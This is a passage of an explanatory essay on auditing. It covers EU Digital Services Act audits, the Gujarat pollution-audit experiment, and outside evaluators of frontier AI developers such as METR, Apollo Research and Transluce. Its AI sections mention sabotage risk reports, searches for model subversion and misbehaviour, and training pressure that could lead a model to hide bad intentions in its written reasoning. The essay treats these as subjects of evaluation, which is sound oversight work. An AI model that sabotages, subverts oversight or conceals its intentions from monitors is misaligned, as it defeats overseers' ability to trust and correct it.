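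The EU requires reasonable assurance under its Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, defines reasonable assurance as "high but not absolute". *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to the services covered in August 2026. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that ChatGPT has until the end of December to comply. Its first audit report is then due within a year.

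### How large an error counts

Even with plenty of evidence, an auditor needs to decide on materiality, which is how large an error must be to affect the verdict. An unexplained $50 doesn't matter in the accounts of a company with $1 billion in revenue, but it might matter in those of a school fair.

Ernst & Young (EY), which audits Google's services under the DSA, mostly uses a 5% threshold for failure. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) prints the rule beside each finding. Google fails an obligation if its controls worked properly for less than 95% of the period, if the error rate exceeded 5%, or if another problem was serious by its nature.

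A percentage depends on what the auditor counts. At the end of the period, one of Google Maps' seven policies was missing in two of the EU's 24 official languages. That is 14% of the policies, well above the threshold, but only 1.2% of the translations (two of 168). The choice of what to count would decide the verdict in a closer case, but it didn't matter here because another policy had been available in only three languages for most of the year.

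A uniform threshold also counts all errors equally, however harmful they are. Five per cent of a year is about 18 days. If a translation is missing for that long, a few users are inconvenienced, but if a control that stops adults from contacting children fails for that long, the harm could be grave. EY's exception for serious failings covers such cases but leaves them to the auditor's discretion. A lower threshold for obligations where errors do more damage would be safer.

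### Why liability favours yes-or-no questions

Investors can sue financial auditors who give false assurance. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, reports one commenter's view that if AI auditors face the same liability, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. For example, a bank's records can settle in court whether a clerk approved every refund above $100, but an auditor who had called the bank's controls "adequate" would have to defend that judgement against the other side's experts. NTIA adds that auditors without agreed standards may have to weigh many factors anyway, and that it is then critical for them to disclose their scope and method.

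The argument describes auditors' incentives well, but the questions that are easiest to defend may not be the important ones. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as those to children or elections. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 audit reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process. For example, platforms must do a risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do one, but none of the three said that a particular feature should have had one, which would have required an opinion on what "critical" means.

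Some auditors gave no conclusion on the hardest questions. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised its members that they should often give no conclusion on obligations the Commission was already investigating, saying the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds no legal justification for such gaps.

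FTI Consulting criticised X's handling of systemic risks in 2024 despite an open investigation. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another auditor, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation. Lawmakers could give auditors less reason to withhold conclusions by holding them liable for careless work, but not for a well-documented opinion that a regulator later rejects.

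### One failure is enough

DSA auditors give each obligation one of three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. They also give each service an overall opinion, which must be negative if any of these conclusions is negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
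| Overall opinion: negative | 84% | 83% |
| Overall opinion: positive, with or without comments | 5% | 9% |
| No overall opinion | 11% | 9% |
| Obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

(The figures for obligations leave out those on which the auditor reached no conclusion.)

The share of negative conclusions on obligations almost halved, but the share of services with a negative overall opinion barely changed. Google's services have about 70 obligations each. If a service had a 99% chance of satisfying each one, independently of the others, it would still fail overall about half the time, and with a 94% chance it would nearly always fail.

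Google objects to this rule. EY found that Google's five services met 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%, but all five received a negative overall opinion. Google is right that the overall opinion hardly distinguishes a good service from a bad one. Google's own figure of 94% is not much better, because it gives a missing policy summary the same weight as a failure to assess risks to children.

Readers learn more from the results for individual obligations than from an overall verdict. In 2025, 43% of the reports reached a negative conclusion on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content and explain how to challenge them. A regulator can act on that figure because it identifies a specific failure, which "83% of services failed" does not.

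Even these conclusions are not fully comparable. In 2024 Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion, and in 2025 it had the highest share of negative conclusions. But its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article, so a single failing could count several times. Auditors also disagreed about what to do when the Commission had many investigations open. X received a negative overall opinion because of its open investigations, despite having no negative conclusion on any obligation, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

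KPMG, which audited TikTok in the first round, describes the results as a steady improvement. Platforms may well have improved, but the second round also included four new services, and auditors may have become more lenient.

### What a positive conclusion covers

A positive audit conclusion shows only that a company met the criteria, which may be lenient. According to Holznagel, EY's criteria for its audit of Facebook were the text of the law plus Facebook's own definitions of vague terms, and the contract stated that EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. For example, platforms must act against users who "frequently" post illegal content, and Facebook's threshold starts at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Outsiders learned this from the supporting detail in the audit report, which was more useful than the verdict because they can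 now argue that the threshold is too generous.

Under the Commission's rules, the conclusion is "positive with comments" when a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has doubts about that benchmark. The same grade therefore covers both a small suggestion about paperwork and a serious doubt about whether the company's standard is adequate. A separate grade for doubtful benchmarks would let readers tell the two apart.

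Holznagel also criticises EY, KPMG and Deloitte for declining to give any assurance about the design, operation and monitoring of algorithmic systems. These systems determine what people see, so they are a major source of the risks that platforms must assess. A reader who sees only "positive" beside "risk assessment" would probably assume that the auditor had examined these systems.

The platforms' own risk reports, which auditors review, vary greatly in detail. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, examined the third round, which was still incomplete on 1 December. TikTok reported 75.7 million videos labelled as AI-generated, but it was unclear whether this was all of the AI-generated content on the platform. X is under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot Grok generated without people's consent, yet its report treated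 such images mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress on elections and public debate between the first two rounds.

Some auditors do challenge a platform's reasoning. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

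### What key audit matters added to financial audits

For decades, financial auditors gave a one-line opinion surrounded by standard text. Nearly every large company received the same favourable opinion, so investors learned little from it. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required auditors to add "key audit matters", the issues that had needed the most attention. The requirement took effect in the EU in 2016 and, under a slightly different name, in the United States in 2019. A mining company's auditor might explain why the company's reserves were hard to value and how the audit team checked the estimate.

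Gold (2019), in *The consequences of disclosing key audit matters (KAMs)*, summarises a review of 22 studies of this change, and *The impact of key audit matter (KAM) disclosure in audit reports* reviews 49. Some experiments in Canada and the United States found positive effects among investors and financial analysts, but other studies found little or no market reaction, possibly because investors already knew about the risks or assumed that the auditor had dealt with any risk it described.

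More detail did not prevent boilerplate either. Audit partners who had worked with a client for longer knew the company better and had more to explain. They disclosed more matters, described them in more detail and wrote more readable reports, but they also tended to reuse standard wording, which they could copy from the previous year's report.

*Standard KAMs, Canary KAMs, and Naughty KAMs* (2025) examined how investors understand and use these disclosures. It developed a way to sort key audit matters by type of risk, based on a small sample of informed investors. If investors read some matters as warnings and others as routine, an average across all of them could easily miss the effect of the few warnings.

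A similar section might be more useful in AI audits, because readers have fewer other sources. A listed company already discusses its main risks in its accounts, while the bank's customers know almost nothing about the refund agent. The section would have to avoid boilerplate. The auditor could do this by stating which judgement the verdict depended on, for example: "We did not count 12 doubtful refunds that a clerk might also have approved. With them, the error rate would have been 1.1%, and the agent would have failed."

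### A narrative verdict on sabotage risk

METR has used a much longer form of verdict for AI. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed 16 of the report's claims separately. For each claim, METR considered whether the reasoning was sound and whether Anthropic had given enough information, and said whether it agreed. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two.

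METR ranked its objections by whether they would change the main conclusion of Anthropic's report. This ranking applies the idea of materiality to an argument. METR listed nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them.

The narrative form was useful when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It would also have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A pass-or-fail verdict would have been the same for both reports, and readers would not have learned about the weaknesses in the second.

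### Conclusions that rest on private facts

Readers can't check all of METR's reasoning, because some of the evidence is confidential. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not directly penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. METR published the list but not the answers. Its questions led to a correction that an outsider with only the published text could not have prompted. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

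Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report draws a conclusion from facts it does not state, though he doesn't mean this as a criticism. The term does not apply when the report states the facts but readers cannot check them. If an auditor reports 31 improper refunds from 4,000 messages, readers have to trust the auditor's honesty, but they can judge for themselves whether 31 is too many. If the auditor writes only that confidential tests were reassuring, readers have to trust its judgement as well. The withheld facts may also be the assessor's own, as when an evaluator keeps its test questions private.

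Shlegeris classifies several assessments by whether they depend on a company's secrets and whether they make companies easy to compare.

| Assessment | Depends on the company's unstated facts | Easy to compare companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Yes | No |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Slightly | No, deliberately |
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | No | Yes |
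| SaferAI's ratings of risk management | No | Yes |

Making companies easy to compare puts pressure on them to improve, but it also gives them a reason to withhold private information that could make them look worse than a rival. METR accepted this trade-off in its Frontier Risk Report on four developers. It wrote a private report for each company, then a public one in which it tried not to invite comparisons between them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. The public report can help a regulator learn whether the industry as a whole has a problem, but it is of little use to a bank choosing between the four developers.

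### How to grade silence

When a company discloses nothing, organisations that rate companies from public information can either mark it down or give their best guess. Shlegeris points out that both choices have drawbacks. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI developers, gave Google a poor rating for security because Google had disclosed little about it, so some people at Google DeepMind thought the ratings were less credible. But if raters guess, any company doing worse than they assume benefits from staying silent.

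Suppose a rating covers ten security practices. A company shows that it follows four and discloses nothing about the other six, of which it follows one. A rater who treats silence as failure gives it 4 out of 10, slightly below the 5 it would get with full disclosure, so the company has a reason to disclose more. A rater who guesses that the company follows four of the six gives it 8, which rewards it for staying silent because full disclosure would lower the score to 5.

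The rater can avoid choosing a single figure by publishing "4 confirmed, 6 undisclosed, best guess 8". Customers can use the best guess, and a regulator or journalist can ask about the six that are undisclosed. A single letter grade can't show how much is confirmed and how much is undisclosed.

### Different versions for different readers

Layered publication is one answer to the problem of secrecy. Boards and regulators receive the full report, and the public receives a redacted one. A board needs the embarrassing details to fix the problems they reveal, but some of those details would help attackers. A software industry group also told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. The group has an interest in secrecy, but its prediction is plausible.

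Under the DSA, platforms can remove sensitive information from the reports they publish but not from those they give regulators. The danger is that officials will also withhold information to protect the company. A journalist asked the Commission for X's first risk assessment, and the Commission refused, citing X's commercial interests and its own investigation. Agence Europe reports that the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, found the refusal to be maladministration.

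Public bodies do not always receive the full report either, as the UK parliamentary committee found when it asked Anthropic about METR's redacted evidence. If legislators want regulators to read complete reports, they will have to require it by law.

The public version also has to show readers how much they are missing. Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions to the sabotage report by four tests:

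- **Scope:** what kind of information is missing, and how much?
- **Justification:** are the company's stated reasons sound?
- **Balance:** does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality:** does the missing information affect any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

METR found that the redactions were small and struck a reasonable balance, and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The only ones that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much more compute had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold these details but recommended summarising them, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

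These tests are worth making routine, but reviewers have to apply them strictly. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. Marking every omission would take little space. For example, the public report on the refund agent could omit the messages that fooled it, explain that fraudsters might copy them, and still give the 31 improper refunds, the 4,000 messages and the 1% limit.

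## Do audits work when the company chooses and pays the auditor?

The auditor who reported 31 improper refunds probably hopes that the bank will hire it again next year. The bank can take advantage of this at four points:

1. It can ask several auditors how they would test the refund agent, and choose the one with the easiest test.
2. It can offer a fee too low to pay for proper work, or withhold part of the fee until it has seen a draft.
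3. It can take its business elsewhere after an unfavourable report.
4. It can decide which logs, software versions and staff the auditor sees.

The third point can outweigh an auditor's concern for its reputation. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client that would stay for five more years unless it received an unfavourable report. Such a report puts $1 million at risk. If the public discovered that the auditor had been too lenient, the auditor would lose $5 million in other business. With a 5% chance of discovery, leniency costs the auditor only $250,000 on average. The chance would have to exceed 20% for honesty to be more profitable.

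The fourth point applies even to an evaluator that takes no money from a developer, because it still needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested what happens when a regulator removes most of these pressures at once. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 High Court scheme requires highly polluting factories there to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the regulator a report in a standard format.

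The scheme had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, factories, auditors and officials told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

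The researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system.

| Change | How it worked | What it prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each factory's auditor by lot | Shopping for a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit | Fees that depended on the result or didn't cover the work |
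| Re-checks | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning | False readings that nobody would discover |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Earning as much for careless work as for careful work |

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the other factories to measure how honest audits were under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The gap between reported and true readings was especially wide for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues write in their summary of the study that auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Many false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower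 readings would have attracted more attention.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself. The same firm reported more truthfully when the factory had not chosen it and someone might check its work, so the improvement was not due to recruiting more honest people. Licensing only auditors of good character would have left much of the problem unsolved.

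About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those under the old one. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit. Few studies of auditing have measured a reform's effect on the harm it was meant to reduce.

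The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors who receive a higher fee can still take bribes. Without random assignment, auditors whose work is re-checked still benefit from being known as lenient. Random assignment also requires a fee that covers the cost of the measurements. The researchers found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. The new system did not increase participation, and roughly 30% of factories submitted no report under either system. New York, where enforcement was also weak, had a similar gap in reporting.

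The suspicious readings just below the limit were visible only because auditors had to report a number for each pollutant, not just whether it passed. Officials in New York could look for a similar pattern in bias audits, such as implausibly many impact ratios between 0.80 and 0.82, without examining the hiring tools themselves.

### Evidence from other kinds of audit

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audit systems in fields including finance, environmental protection and health. The researchers found large differences in who selects auditors, who accredits them, what they may see and what must happen after they report. They concluded that requiring audits is unlikely, on its own, to make AI companies accountable. They recommended a national system for reporting AI incidents, to help decide which systems need an audit, and an oversight board to accredit auditors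 and help them get access.

Research on factory working conditions supports their concern about selection. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply large brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the inspection than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had inspected the factory before, and when their team had less training. The inspectors were not assigned at random, so these are correlations, but they agree with the results from Gujarat.

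An accredited auditor failed to catch fraud at the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Under EU law, PIP chose and paid the approved body that certified its implants, the large German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV inspected PIP's quality system for years while PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, some 300,000 women had PIP implants.

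The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that approved bodies had no general duty to arrive unannounced, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, although they had to act on evidence of a defect. An inspector could have met the ordinary requirements with no real chance of catching PIP, which makes the audit ceremonial even though a respected body issued the certificate. A French appeal court still later held TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law now requires unannounced visits at least once every five years. Checking PIP's invoices might have revealed more than another visit, because a company that buys too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sells must be using something else.

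### Which parts would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord paid $5 million a year into a common fund, the $30 million would cover 30 moderate-assurance audits at $1 million each. Someone other than the companies would have to decide how to spend it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

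Random assignment is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat because there are fewer auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than the researchers could use. A frontier developer might have only four suitable evaluators for a given job. Random assignment is still worthwhile with four, because if one is lenient, a company that can choose will hire it every time, while a lottery will select it a quarter of the time. The organiser would need a separate lottery for each speciality, and the company should be able to object to an evaluator on security grounds. Somebody else would have to rule on the objection, because otherwise the company could reject evaluators until it got the one it wanted.

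AI audits are easier to re-check than factory emissions in one respect. Emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer can get different readings, whereas a developer can save the exact version of a model so that a second team can run the same test on it. But the second team needs access too, which doubles the number of outsiders with sensitive information. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, and that inconsistent methods already make results hard to compare. It would be cheaper for the second team to re-score a random sample of the first team's transcripts.

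Paying auditors for accuracy is the measure that transfers worst to AI audits. The Gujarat researchers could check an auditor's reading against another reading from the same chimney, but no second measurement can check a judgement such as "catastrophic risk is very low". An auditor could earn a bonus for finding faults that the organiser had planted, but a bonus based on the auditor's overall judgement would reward agreement with whoever decided the correct answer.

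A regulator that wants quick results should start with the common fund and re-checks, since both can begin before more auditors enter the field. The fund removes the company's control over the fee, and re-checks raise the chance that somebody will discover a lenient report. Until the fund's managers also chose the auditor, these measures would do less to discourage auditors from being lenient to win repeat business.

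### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Neither of the two arrangements from late 2026 copies Gujarat, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. Their terms differ considerably.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | A defined task for each of four organisations |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Limited, and partly confined to people OpenAI has approved |
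| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, though Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential or other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors write their own reports, but some subjects are off limits |

METR takes no fee from Anthropic. It refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Transluce is also accepting no payment for its work at OpenAI, though it accepts computing, equipment and desk space.

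OpenAI gave each assessor a narrower question. Apollo Research will search for subversion, Transluce will review internal tests, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

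In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent check.

The rules on conversations are the most restrictive part of OpenAI's terms. If an engineer tells Apollo Research that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI considerable power over undocumented evidence.

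Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

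Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. This omission is serious because the trouble behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before release. The full findings will at least reach people with authority, on a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also disclose which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused. This is an easy and useful rule for any evaluator, because a list of refusals shows outsiders what access to press for.

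Anthropic's terms are better for outsiders on almost every line of the table, but they are still unproven. METR's reports of 5 November came from an assessment that began before the October announcement, and that assessment's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just material in the narrow categories. If a later report under the new terms withholds as much evidence as those reports did, the categories are too wide.

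Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

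An outside evaluator can be a meaningful check on a company's reasoning, even without authority over its decisions. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the claim only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

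### Safeguards when the company keeps the choice

Most proposals let the company choose its auditor and try to limit the damage. The cheapest measure is to disclose the auditor's ties to the company, but this can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount their advice enough. Disclosure works better if it gives somebody grounds to disqualify the auditor, instead of leaving each reader to guess how much the tie matters.

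A common standard at least makes disclosures comparable. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators, covering their independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. A reader can then see whether an evaluator lacked a condition others had. AEF-1 is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its terms can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on them.

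Limits on revenue from one client need adjusting for such a small market. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra precautions when a client of public importance, such as a listed company, supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two consecutive years. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally resign. An AI auditor that earned equal fees from the six companies in the White House accord, and had no other clients, would get 16.7% of its fees from each and exceed the 15% threshold with all of them. A common fund would also solve this problem, because no single company would be the client.

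Cooling-off periods are meant to stop auditors from favoring a company because they hope to work there. US law bars a firm from auditing a public company for a year if someone from the audit team becomes the company's chief executive or chief financial officer. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for assessors. Cooling-off periods matter most for people who leave an auditor for a developer, since they may have been lenient with their next employer. A long ban on moves from developer to auditor would remove scarce expertise, because someone who left a developer two years ago may be its best-informed critic.

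All these rules need someone to enforce them. In US accounting, a board that Congress created after Enron's collapse does this. Its inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They pick riskier audits more often, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. That is still a high failure rate for an old profession with detailed standards, and investors would not know about it without inspections.

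The board did not change who chooses the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported mandatory rotation of audit firms, but the reform did not include it. Rotation would have limited repeat business but would not have added re-checks of the auditors' work, and Gujarat already had a form of rotation when its audits were failing. A supervisor for AI auditors should therefore first pay to repeat a sample of their work.

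### The case for internal assessment

Companies argue, with some justification, that most assessment should stay in-house. Their own staff can test a model throughout training and stop a run the same day they find a problem, while an outsider who arrives just before release can do little but object. Staff also know which odd results have harmless explanations, and their testing doesn't create a new way for the model's weights to leak. OpenAI has described outside evaluations as a supplement to its own, and for GPT-5 it arranged external tests of abilities such as long autonomous work, deception and hacking. Anthropic insists that it remains responsible for the safety of its models even when outside evaluators are involved. This is right, because a developer that relied on an auditor's approval instead of its own checks would end up with fewer checks.

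Internal teams face all the pressures that outside auditors face, but more strongly, because the company chooses them, pays their whole salary and decides on their promotion. Outsiders can help by repeating a random sample of the internal team's tests to measure how far its results can be trusted. For example, if a developer's staff run 500 tests and outsiders repeat 50 of them at random and get a materially different result in two, then about 20 of the 500 results are probably wrong, with a plausible range from about 5 to 70.

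### When a finding changes a product

Publicly naming companies has sometimes been enough. In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three named companies' software for classifying faces as male or female, including the system whose high average accuracy hid its errors on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

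| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved, while the two that had not been named, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This suggests that naming mattered but does not prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement carried over to other faces.

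The finding was unusually hard to ignore. Journalists could print each company's number beside a rival's, and engineers could reduce it by training on better data, without giving up the product. The researchers had no contract with the companies that publishing could put at risk, and they later repeated the measurements.

Companies find it easier to ignore an audit when acting on it would hurt them more than the embarrassment of ignoring it. X rejected FTI Consulting's recommendations and hired a different auditor. A frontier developer may lose far more from delaying a model by a month than from a critical paragraph in a long report. Vague findings also make audits easier to ignore, because a company told to "strengthen governance" can announce a new committee and say it has complied.

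Some findings have no agreed consequence. When METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, nobody outside Anthropic could require the company to act as though they had. NPR reported that METR's companion report on faster AI research prompted public calls for regulation, but that effect depends on politicians' attention, which the next report may not get.

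A better contract would, at little cost, name the person who must answer each serious finding, set a deadline and include advance payment for a second test. If the bank's auditor returns in three months and sends another 4,000 messages, the bank cannot close the matter with a memo. Someone must also have the power to act if the number of improper refunds is still 31. Gujarat's regulator had such power but made little use of the audits because it did not believe them. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the scheme, complaining that the regulator never followed up on the reports.
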